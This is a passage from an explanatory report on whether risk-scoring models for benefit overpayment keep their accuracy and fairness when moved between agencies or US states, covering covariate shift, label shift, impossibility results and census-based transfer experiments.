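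$$\text{flag rate}_B=\text{recall}\times b+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-b)$$

Everything here except *b* is known, and solving for it gives

$$b=\frac{\text{flag rate}_B-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}=\frac{0.112-0.10}{0.70-0.10}=0.02$$

Only 200 of Agency B's recipients are overpaid, and the model flags 140 of them. It flags 1,120 recipients in total, so its hit rate is 12.5%.

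Lipton and colleagues state the result for any number of outcomes. They arrange the source's test results in a confusion matrix $C$, whose entries are the shares of cases with each combination of prediction and true outcome. If $\mu$ lists how often the model makes each prediction in the target, and *w* lists how much more or less common each outcome has become, then $\mu=Cw$ and $w=C^{-1}\mu$. For the two agencies:

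$$\begin{pmatrix}0.112\\0.888\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.07&0.09\\0.03&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.20\\1.089\end{pmatrix}$$

Overpayment is a fifth as common at Agency B, and correct payment is 1.089 times as common.

Apart from label shift itself, the method requires that every outcome in the target also occur in the source, and that the matrix have an inverse. With a yes-or-no outcome, the second condition means that recall and the false-positive rate must differ. The model can be a black box, biased or badly calibrated. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a version of the estimator as early as 1966.

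Agency B needs only two numbers from Agency A for this, whereas for inverse-odds weighting it needs Agency A's case records. But one of the two numbers is recall, which Agency A won't know unless it also reviewed some people the model did not flag.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when the base rate is low. If Agency B's correctly paid recipients trigger a flag 11% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because its forms are more confusing, the true base rate is 0.3% and the hit rate is about 2%. If they trigger one 9% of the time, the base rate is 3.6% and the hit rate is about 23%. Agency B could not detect a one-percentage-point difference without reviewing cases. A flag rate below 10% would give a negative base rate, so the agency would at least know that the label shift assumption or one of Agency A's numbers was wrong.

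An agency can get a steadier estimate by using the full range of scores instead of just the flags. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, study a method that finds the outcome frequencies under which the target's scores are most likely. Its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's, depending on the size of the shift. The method requires a model that is well calibrated at the source.

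Agency B can correct individual predictions too. Under label shift, everyone's odds of overpayment change by the same factor, which is the new odds in the whole population divided by the old ones. Here that is (2/98)/(10/90), or about 0.18. A flagged person's odds at Agency A were 700 to 900. Multiplying them by this factor gives 1 to 7, the same 12.5% as before. The correction doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

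### One flag count, two answers

Agency B now has two sets of results from a single count of flags:

| | Agency A | Agency B, covariate shift | Agency B, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 700 | 490 | 140 |
| Overpaid but not flagged | 300 | 317 | 60 |
| Base rate | 10% | 8.1% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 43.75% | 43.75% | 12.5% |
| Recall | 70% | 61% | 70% |
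| False-positive rate | 10% | 6.9% | 10% |
| All errors, as a share of cases | 12% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

Both of the right-hand columns fit everything Agency B has observed, but they can lead to opposite decisions. If a needless review costs 0.3 times as much as finding an overpayment is worth, the model produces a net gain of 301 (490 − 0.3 × 630) under covariate shift but a net loss of 154 under label shift, in which case Agency B would do better to review nobody.

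The last row can be misleading because the model makes fewer errors overall at Agency B than at Agency A under either assumption. A supplier could truthfully advertise better accuracy even if seven out of eight flags were wrong.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the difficulty is general. Suppose an analyst knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the source and the exact distribution of inputs in the target. The analyst can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the target if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible $P(Y \mid X)$ there (Proposition 1).

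Anyone who knows $P(Y \mid X)$ and the inputs can calculate a classifier's error rate. But if two different versions of $P(Y \mid X)$ both fit the available data, the data can't determine the error rate of every classifier. One example is a classifier that predicts "no" wherever the first version gives the outcome a higher probability than the second does, and "yes" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier makes more errors under the first version than under the second, although the available data are identical. Measuring a model's accuracy without outcomes is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible model.

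From this they conclude (Corollary 1) that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate it with a source population made of two bell curves, one for each outcome, and a target made of the same curves in different proportions. Either covariate shift or label shift could have produced that target, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

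The two error rates are equal if the two groups are equally large at the source and the classifier's cut-off is midway between the curves. Garg and colleagues say the rates differ for every classifier, which isn't quite true, and the last step of their calculation has a sign error. The corollary doesn't depend on this detail, and the hit rates can be far apart even when the overall error rates are close, as they are for Agency B.

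The same paper also proposes a practical method that often works. It finds the confidence cut-off at which the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy in the source, then uses the share of target cases above that cut-off to estimate accuracy in the target. The estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average for new versions of a large photo collection, but by 18 points for photos of everyday objects that included subtypes missing from the training data. An agency whose recipients include types of people the source agency never had should expect an error closer to 18 points. The method also estimates only overall accuracy, which is the least informative row of the table.

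### Narrowing the range

Agency B can sometimes rule out label shift without knowing any outcomes. Suppose Agency A divides its flags into high and medium scores. Among its overpaid recipients, 40% score high and 30% score medium. Among those paid correctly, 2% score high and 8% score medium. Under label shift, the same base rate must fit both of Agency B's counts. If 500 of Agency B's 10,000 recipients score high and 620 score medium, the high count implies a base rate of about 8% and the medium count implies a negative one, so this isn't label shift.

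However, the test can't confirm label shift. Counts of 276 and 844 fit a base rate of 2% perfectly, but any counts are compatible with covariate shift. Under covariate shift with the score band as the input, the hit rate would be 39%.

Knowing whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it helps more. Lipton and colleagues cite earlier work that links covariate shift to models that predict effects from causes, and label shift to models that predict causes from effects, as in medical diagnosis. A benefit model typically does both, since a new job can cause an overpayment, while a mismatch between declared income and tax records is a symptom of one. Neither assumption may hold exactly for such a model, and a selection diagram is a way to work out which parts each applies to.

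An agency that doesn't know whether the covariate-shift assumption holds can also calculate a range of results. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that nobody can test this assumption without outcomes from the target, so they let it fail by a controlled amount. For a yes-or-no outcome, they multiply every case's odds by the same factor, $e^{\eta}$, and see how the results change. They choose a sensible range for the factor by considering which base rates are plausible in the target.

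A test of this on heart patients used those who had declined to join a surgery trial as the source and those who had joined as the target. In the source, 18.6% died within ten years. For assumed target death rates from half to double that figure, the model's Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

For Agency B, covariate shift and label shift are two points on the same scale, with factors of 1 and 0.18. A base rate of 5% corresponds to a factor of about 0.53 and a hit rate of 29%, and a base rate of 10% to a factor of about 1.36 and a hit rate of 51%. An official who is sure only that the base rate is between 2% and 10% should therefore expect a hit rate anywhere from 12.5% to 51%. Even that range assumes that the odds change equally for flagged and unflagged people.

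With a reliable base rate, perhaps from a random audit done for another purpose, Agency B could answer part of the question without such an assumption. If only 200 people are overpaid, at most 200 of the 1,120 flags can be correct, so the hit rate can't exceed 18%, far below Agency A's 43.75%.

### Why reweighting has no general guarantee

An agency might hope that covariate shift is at least a safe assumption to build on when it adapts a model. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that it guarantees surprisingly little. In their set-up, a learning method receives cases with outcomes from the source and cases without outcomes from the target, and has to produce a good classifier for the target. They consider three assumptions:

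- covariate shift;
- that the two populations have similar distributions of inputs;
- that some classifier of the kind under consideration has a low error rate in both populations.

Earlier work had shown that the last two assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift plus only one of them is not. For either pair, any learning method and any amount of data, they can construct a source and a target that satisfy both assumptions but give the method at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target cases wrong.

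Suppose everyone at Agency A has been on benefit for an odd number of months, and everyone at Agency B for an even number. Nobody at Agency A is overpaid. The two distributions of time on benefit are almost identical, and covariate shift holds because no input value occurs at both agencies, so $P(Y \mid X)$ can't differ between them at any shared value. But Agency B's recipients could all be overpaid, or none, and no calculation on the available data can determine which.

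This example violates overlap, Steingrimsson and colleagues' second condition, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise when overlap holds. Giving the missing cases a tiny probability at the source would restore overlap, yet no realistic sample would contain them. The positive result needs enough source data for every type of case, and in a file with thirty inputs, hardly any two cases are exactly alike.

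No real benefit system treats odd and even months differently. Agencies rely on the further assumption that similar files carry similar risks. This is often reasonable, but it fails wherever a rule has a sharp cutoff, such as an income limit that applies in only one agency.

They also show that, with the same available data, reweighting can greatly improve predictions on one task and badly worsen them on another. Suppose Agency A's recipients are spread evenly between 0 and 100 months on benefit, and all of them are overpaid except those between 85 and 95 months. Agency B's recipients have all been on benefit for more than 95 months. The model can use only a single cut-off, predicting overpayment below it and correct payment above it.

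Without weights, the best cut-off for Agency A's data is 85 months. It misclassifies only the 5% of people above 95 months, and it would clear everyone at Agency B. With weights, only Agency A's cases above 95 months count. They are all overpaid, so the cut-off moves up to 100 months and the model flags everyone at Agency B. Weighting therefore cuts the error rate at Agency B from 100% to 0 if all its recipients are overpaid, but raises it from 0 to 100% if none are.

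The second case as described violates covariate shift, because people above 95 months are overpaid at Agency A and not at Agency B. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in the proof of their first theorem by separating odd from even months, so that the two agencies share no values above 95. Covariate shift then holds in both cases, and the weights are still as likely to do harm as good.

These are worst cases, and they don't show that reweighting usually fails. They do mean that an agency can't justify reweighting merely by pointing out that its caseload looks different and that it has corrected for the difference. It would help most to assume that a classifier has a low error rate in both places, but Agency B can't check that assumption without outcomes.

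### Guarantees about groups

A validation's finding that the model treats groups equally may also fail to carry over, even when the overall figures do. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines covariate shift and label shift separately within each group.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which particular gaps between groups stay the same. The gap in flag rates is unchanged if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. The gap in error rates, meaning recall and the false-positive rate, is unchanged if the inputs have the same distribution among people with the same group and the same outcome. That second condition is label shift within each group. *Transferring Fairness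 under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* proves a special case: if a model has equal error rates and only the relative sizes of the groups change, its error rates remain equal. (*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) mainly concerns training methods.)

Suppose that at Agency A, younger and older recipients both have a base rate of 10%, and the model has 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate for each group. The groups then have equal error rates, flag rates and hit rates (the share of flags that are correct). At Agency B, the base rate is still 10% for older recipients but only 2% for younger ones, while recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged. The groups still have equal error rates, but the model now flags 16% of older recipients and 11.2% of younger ones, and its flags are correct 43.75% of the time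 for older recipients and 12.5% for younger ones. Agency B could therefore call the model fair or unfair, depending on which of Agency A's measures it uses.

An agency that can put an upper limit on the shift can also put one on the resulting gap between groups. Chen and colleagues derive upper bounds on the gap in the target. The simplest bound takes the gap at the source and adds, for each group, the largest plausible shift multiplied by the most the gap can grow per unit of shift. In the example, each percentage point of change in a group's base rate moves its flag rate by 0.6 points. If only the younger group's base rate can change, and by no more than 8 points, the gap in flag rates can't exceed 4.8 points.

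Real shifts often involve several changes at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. They then tested separately for each kind of change and found that the Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs themselves differed. None of the requirements for carrying over a fairness result were met.

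In their other case, they trained a model on general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, then moved it to cardiac units in the same hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. An agency that compared only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal.

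### Guarantees and shifts compared

In this table, "survives" means that Agency A's figure still holds at Agency B, and "correctable" means that Agency B can calculate a new figure without reviewing any of its own cases.

| Guarantee | Covariate shift | Label shift | Any other change in $P(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Correctable by weighting | Correctable from the flag rate | Needs local outcomes |
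| Recall and false-positive rate | Correctable by weighting | Survives | Needs local outcomes |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Correctable by weighting | Survives | Needs local outcomes |
| Calibration | Survives if predicted risks were right for every type of case; otherwise correctable | Correctable by adjusting the odds | Needs local outcomes |
| Equal error rates between groups | Correctable by weighting within each group | Survives if label shift holds within each group | Needs local outcomes |
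| Equal hit rates between groups | Correctable by weighting within each group | Correctable from each group's flag rate, if label shift holds within each group | Needs local outcomes |
| Equal flag rates between groups | Survives if each group's inputs have the same distribution; otherwise count the flags | Same as for covariate shift | Same as for covariate shift |

Equal flag rates are the only guarantee in the table that Agency B can always check without outcomes, since it only has to run the model and count the flags. Every "correctable" entry depends on Agency B correctly identifying which column applies to it. A mixture of covariate shift and label shift generally belongs in the last column, as does a difference in the agencies' rules or in how staff record what they find.

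## Experiments that move models between US states

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift are useful only if real differences between places take one of those forms. This is hard to test with benefit agencies, because their forms, rules, reviewers and records all differ at once. Researchers have instead used the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. People in every state are legally required to answer essentially the same questions, and their answers include the outcome that a model has to predict. A researcher can train a model on data from Nebraska, run it on data from Louisiana and count its mistakes immediately, without the count depending on which cases someone chose to investigate.

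### The census tasks

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turned the survey's public files into five yes-or-no prediction tasks. The one closest to benefit administration uses 19 facts about a person, including age, race and sex, to predict whether that person has public health insurance. It covers only people with incomes below $30,000, and it excludes those 65 and over because nearly all of them qualify for Medicare, the federal programme for the elderly. The other tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, lives at the same address as a year ago, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

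These tasks are hard, so a model has little accuracy to lose. On national data for 2018, a standard method that combines many small decision trees got 78.5% of the coverage cases right, while giving everyone the same answer would have been right 70.2% of the time. A loss of eight points in a new state is therefore about as large as the model's entire gain over giving everyone the same answer.

Ding and colleagues trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from another. They found that accuracy could go up or down, and called the results "unpredictable." When accuracy falls, the remedy depends on the cause.

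### Splitting a loss into its causes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts who has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was right for 70% of people there, but for only 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may have dropped because Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or because similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states.

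To separate these explanations, write $R_A(x)$ for the model's error rate among people of type *x* in the source and $R_B(x)$ for its error rate among people of the same type in the target. The two can only be compared for types that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population *S*, in which each type has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

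where *p* and *q* are its frequencies in the source and the target. The weight is large for types that are common in both and close to zero for types that are rare in either. The rise in the error rate then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_A]-E_A[R_A]}_{\text{mix: source to shared}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_B-R_A]}_{\text{conditional shift}}+\underbrace{E_B[R_B]-E_S[R_B]}_{\text{mix: shared to target}}$$

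The middle part changes only the place, and the outer parts change only the mix of people.

Invented figures show how this could work for the nine-point loss. Suppose students are 20% of the source and 60% of the target. The model is wrong about 38% of students and 28% of other people in the source, and about 43% and 33% in the target. That gives the overall error rates of 30% and 39%. By the formula, students make up 36% of the shared population. In that population, the model would be wrong 31.6% of the time with the source's error rates and 36.6% with the target's. So the first change of mix accounts for 1.6 of the nine points, conditional shift for 5.0 (56% of the loss), and the second change of mix for 2.4.

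When a model has many inputs, hardly any two people match exactly on all of them. Cai and colleagues work around this by training a second model to predict which state a record came from, then giving the most weight to records whose state it can't predict. Their broad conclusions changed little when they tried other definitions of the shared population.

The split can help an agency choose a remedy. If performance fell because the mix of people changed, the agency can reweight its old data or collect outcomes for the types of people who were rare in the source. If it fell because of conditional shift, the agency needs new local outcomes or additional inputs. But the calculation requires outcomes from the target, so an agency can use it to explain a loss in performance but not to forecast one.

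The conditional part also includes label shift, which an agency might have been able to correct using only its flag count. Cai and colleagues point out that the same calculation can be done with the outcome in place of the inputs, which would test for label shift directly.

### How often conditional shift is to blame

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a 2023 conference paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, reports the largest set of results from this method. It compares 22 learning methods on census, taxi and traffic-accident data. Its main analysis covers 169 source-target pairs, of which 150 are moves from one state's census data to that of another state or Puerto Rico. The rest are moves between years, between cities' taxi records or between states' accident records.

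Liu and colleagues report their main result inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of "169 source-target pairs" with accuracy losses above 8 points, but later they put the figure at 87.2%. According to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs, including those with small losses. Among only the pairs that lost more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. These percentages fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 (or twice those numbers), so probably a little over a quarter of the 169 moves caused a loss that large. The 80% seems to be a loose version of the 87.2% result.

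Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) have since revised the paper under a new title, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. In the August 2025 version, they extend the tests to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again find that conditional shift is the most common kind.

For a public agency, the moves between states matter more than the taxi rides. The 2023 appendix includes twelve experiments in which a model from one state goes to each of the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, and it counts losses of more than 5 points:

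| Task | Source | Places with a loss above 5 points (of 50) | Of these, mainly conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coverage | Nebraska | 39 | 32 |
| Public coverage | Texas | 34 | 33 |
| Public coverage | Florida | 29 | 28 |
| Public coverage | Indiana | 13 | 11 |
| Income | Connecticut | 24 | 24 |
| Income | Massachusetts | 22 | 21 |
| Income | California | 14 | 13 |
| Income | South Dakota | 9 | 9 |
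| Same address | Mississippi | 34 | 28 |
| Same address | New York | 31 | 30 |
| Same address | California | 17 | 9 |
| Same address | Pennsylvania | 17 | 17 |

In total, models lost more than 5 points in 283 of the 600 moves, and conditional shift was the main cause in 255 of those (90%). In slightly more than half of the moves, the loss was 5 points or less, so an agency that reuses a model without checking it won't necessarily see a large drop. But if it does, reweighting the old test results to match its own caseload would usually not have predicted the drop.

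### Nebraska to Louisiana

Among the census tasks, the worst move between states that Liu and colleagues examine in detail took a coverage model from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 16.5 points. About 10 of those points (62%) came from conditional shift, meaning that similar people had different outcomes in the two states, and about 6 came from the different mix of people.

The researchers don't say what was different about Louisiana, but a likely explanation is its eligibility rules for Medicaid, the main public insurance for people with low incomes. These rules vary by state. In 2018, the year of these data, Louisiana had opened Medicaid to most adults with low incomes, and Nebraska had not. A single adult without children who earned $12,000 could get Medicaid in Louisiana but generally not in Nebraska, so two people with identical survey answers could have different outcomes.

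The same explanation fits the top four rows of the table. Of those four source states, only Indiana had opened Medicaid in this way by 2018, as most of the country had. Indiana's model also had large losses in the fewest places. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since Texas supplied four times as many training records as Indiana. Four states are too few to prove the explanation, but anyone could have looked up the difference in Medicaid rules before running a model.

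### California to Puerto Rico

A model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy when moved from California to Puerto Rico, with 89% of the loss due to conditional shift. Liu and colleagues compared similar people in the two places and found the largest differences among college graduates with full-time jobs in fields such as management, business and education. They reasoned that these jobs depend on communication and that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The survey data include how well people speak English, but the income task omits this information. Adding it cut the loss to 2.1 points.

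This result is encouraging because it suggests that a conditional shift can come from one missing input. If language affects pay and the model doesn't know which language each person speaks, the same record predicts different pay in the two places. Adding language to the record may remove that difference. So whether a difference counts as covariate shift or conditional shift depends on what the agency records as well as on how the places differ.

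English ability may instead be a stand-in for living in a poorer economy, much as language skills in Pearl and Bareinboim's example were only a proxy for age. In California, people who speak little English tend to earn less. A model that learns this will predict low incomes for most people in Puerto Rico, and it will usually be right, because 89.4% of workers there earn $50,000 or less, compared with 58.9% in California. It would usually be right even if English had no effect on pay in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added English to a model moved from California to South Dakota, accuracy did not improve noticeably, which fits either explanation.

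The loss of 2.1 points from California's accuracy also makes the model look better than it was. With English included, it was right about 80% of the time in Puerto Rico. Predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 89% of the time, if the test sample had the same incomes as the full data. An agency that looked only at the small drop could have adopted the model without noticing that this simpler rule may have been more accurate.

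Comparing the race and sex of workers in California and Puerto Rico would not have revealed the problem either. In the income data, 38% of workers in California are non-white, compared with 34% in Puerto Rico and 10% in South Dakota. Puerto Rico matches California much more closely than South Dakota does on race and sex. But 41% of workers earn over $50,000 in California, compared with 27% in South Dakota and 11% in Puerto Rico.

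### Choosing among models

An agency with several models to choose from might take the one that performed best at the source. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works by training thousands of versions for each move and comparing each version's accuracy in the two places. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy accounts for:

| Move | Accuracy loss (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
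|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Coverage, New York in 2010 to New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row shows an artificial test in which the researchers changed only the proportions of people under and over 25. Accuracy fell more than it did between California and Puerto Rico, but the models that were best before the change were mostly still best after it. Between states, a good score in the source state was a much weaker predictor of a good score in the new one.

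*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and health, reports a different pattern, in which accuracy after a shift was roughly linearly related to accuracy before it. One reason may be that it tests other kinds of shift. Its coverage task, for example, separates people by disability instead of by state. It also found that losses in accuracy were closely related to changes in the base rate, which a target agency may be able to learn from an audit.

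Methods designed to withstand shifts didn't solve the problem. One family, distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model for the worst case among all populations within some distance of the source. Wang and colleagues found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the size of the distance allowed. In the earlier paper, combinations of decision trees were among the most accurate models in the target in six of seven moves, but only because they had started from a higher level. They lost about as much accuracy as the others.

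### Do causal inputs transfer better?

In theory, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should be safe to move if those causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Four of the tasks (income, public coverage, unemployment and food stamps) use the American Community Survey.

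For each task, the researchers used published research to sort the inputs. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set also included inputs whose influence was plausible but uncertain, or could run both ways. They called an input anti-causal, or a symptom, if the outcome almost certainly affects it. Of the 19 inputs for public coverage, 8 were causal and 16 were in the wider set. For income, only 4 of 23 were causal. For each set, they then trained a range of models, picked the one that was most accurate at the source, and tested it on the target.

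In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were more accurate than those that used only the causal inputs, both at the source and in the target. The causal models did not have a smaller drop in accuracy between the two. Where the data included symptoms, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the target. Methods that search for stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal inputs. The results held up when the researchers moved single inputs from one set to another.

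Sixteen results in the same direction are hard to dismiss, even though some of these tasks give little evidence about moving a model between places. The coverage task uses TableShift's split by disability, and a diabetes task splits people by race.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, and they describe its guarantee correctly. The theorem they test assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome, and that the way those causes produce it never changes. The inputs may change by any amount. Under those conditions, the causal model has the smallest possible *worst-case* error. Another model can still do better in any particular place, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations the causal inputs predicted better only after a very strong shift. In an example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a stable symptom also predicted the outcome better than its causes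 did.

The census results give reasons to doubt both assumptions. If language skills affect pay, the usual inputs for predicting income leave out a cause. If a state changes who can get Medicaid, the causal inputs no longer have a stable relationship with coverage. Nastl and Hardt conclude that it is now up to those who favour causal methods to find real datasets where they work. That seems fair for methods that choose a model's inputs, but it doesn't count against using a causal diagram to work out which test results still apply.

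In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (June 2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues look for conditions under which causal knowledge does help. They assume that the target has a few outcomes of its own and that an expert can name several sets of inputs that might be stable. In one of their examples, on skin cancer, the first set contains the causes of the disease, and the second adds a symptom that may or may not look the same in both groups of patients. They fit a model for each set on the source's large dataset, then use the target's few cases to choose between the models.

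Whether this works depends on how much the candidates differ in error. For linear regression, the best candidate's error must be lower than the others' by at least the order of $\log(k)/n$, where *k* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of local cases. If the gap is smaller, no method can reliably benefit from having the list. Ordinary cross-validation may need a larger gap, of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With two candidates and 100 local cases, ignoring constants, the first gap is about 0.007 and the second is 0.1.

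To get within ε of the best achievable error, learning a model with *d* inputs from local data alone takes on the order of *d*/ε cases, while choosing from a good list takes on the order of *d* in favourable conditions. For 20 inputs and an ε of 0.01, that would be 20 cases instead of 2,000, again ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues also show that large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the two places differ a lot. These results are for linear models with plenty of source data, and a real risk score may behave differently.

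### What 32 local cases can do

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, also assume that an agency can get a few local outcomes, but they rely on a language model's general knowledge instead of an expert's. They write each survey record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and a language model turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. They train a small neural network on data from the source state to predict the outcome from those numbers, then adjust it using 32 people from the target state whose outcomes they know.

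The experiment covered every ordered pair among the 50 states and Puerto Rico on three tasks (coverage, income and same address), for a total of 7,650 pairs. On the coverage task, the adjustment improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs. The average gain was 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift, which implies an average of only about 0.2 points over the other 2,050.

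An agency can't tell from 32 cases whether its own move belongs to that fifth. It also needs 64 local outcomes in total, because the researchers used another 32 to choose the network's settings. They did the same for the unadjusted models, so the comparison is fair. On the coverage and same-address tasks, dividing the 64 this way worked better than using all of them to choose settings. Even 64 cases are far too few to certify a model, since they would measure an accuracy of 78% only to within about 10 points either way.

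The language model's contribution was less consistent. Zeng and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the best method beat the runner-up by more than one point. Without adjustment, their method was best in 85% of these pairs for income but only 45% for coverage, where ordinary decision trees were often better. With adjustment, it was best in 56% for coverage. Adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by a further 1.4 points. The language models in these tests are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

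The choice of local cases also matters. In the Puerto Rico study, Liu and colleagues added 250 local workers to 20,000 Californian training records. Choosing the 250 from the group with the largest differences, the full-time graduates, improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. But they needed local outcomes to identify that group, so an agency would have to start with a random sample. A sample chosen to improve a model is also unsuitable for measuring its overall accuracy, because it doesn't represent the caseload.

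### Fairness between groups

Ding and colleagues measured demographic parity (equal flag rates between groups) and equality of opportunity (equal recall between groups). When they moved models between states, the gaps between groups could grow or shrink, and accuracy could rise or fall. The gaps were more stable over time than accuracy, but a model that has treated groups equally for years in one state may still not do so in another.

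Training methods meant to reduce the gaps had the same problem. Ding and colleagues applied several of them to the income task, one state at a time, and both the reduction in the gap and the loss of accuracy varied greatly by state. More data didn't necessarily make the gaps smaller either.

Part of the reason may be that a fixed sum of money is high relative to incomes in some places and low in others. The researchers studied this in a widely used dataset from 1994, which is also used to predict who earns more than $50,000. At the time, 76% of all people earned less than that, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A simple model was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. It appeared to work best for the lowest-paid groups because "no" was nearly always the right answer for them. When the researchers moved the threshold, the gaps between groups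 changed substantially. A benefit rule with a fixed income limit could have a similar effect on a model that moves from a rich area to a poor one.

How tight Chen and colleagues' upper bound on such gaps is depends on how large a shift the agency can rule out. The base rate for high incomes differs by 30 points between California and Puerto Rico. Suppose a model has 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate for two groups that start with equal base rates. If one group's base rate could change by 30 points while the other's stayed the same, the bound would allow an 18-point gap in flag rates.

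The gaps can be hard even to measure in a small state. The income data for South Dakota contain 4,899 people, of whom about 255 are non-white women. At the state's average rate, around 70 of these women would earn over $50,000, and a recall figure for the group would depend on those 70 alone.

Differences between places were often larger than differences between groups. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group in a dataset, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. These models made only slightly more errors than the best model trained on the smaller group. That gap was much larger for several of the moves between states. These results cover only total errors, and a model can come close to the best possible total while still making different kinds of errors for different groups.

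### What a survey leaves out

Survey answers differ from agency records. The Census Bureau asks everyone about income in the same way, but benefit agencies may each record it differently. Survey respondents also have no payment at stake, while a claimant who learns what triggers a review has a reason to change what they report.

The census respondents also aren't investigated, so these experiments can't reproduce differences in whom an agency investigates or how its staff judge the evidence. In the four-node diagram of benefit fraud, the experiments vary people's circumstances and how those circumstances lead to the outcome. A model moved between agencies could therefore perform worse than the experiments suggest. It could also perform better, because two neighbouring councils that apply the same national rules may have more in common than Nebraska and Louisiana do.

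The outcomes differ too. Most people know whether they have health insurance, but a recipient may not know about an overpayment, and few people would admit to fraud in a survey. Overpayments are also much rarer than public coverage, which about 30% of people in the national data have. If an outcome affects 2% of cases, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate, so the accuracy losses these researchers measured can't be converted into the number of people an agency would wrongly flag.

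## Follow-up studies of tools used outside the place they were built

Courts, prisons and hospitals have borrowed risk scores from one another for decades, and researchers have sometimes checked how well the scores worked after the move. These studies include influences the census experiments leave out, such as judges who act on a score and police who decide whom to arrest. They are also harder to interpret, because the mix of people, the records and the definition of the outcome often change at once. A study can therefore show that a score performed worse without showing why.

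### The Public Safety Assessment in McLean County

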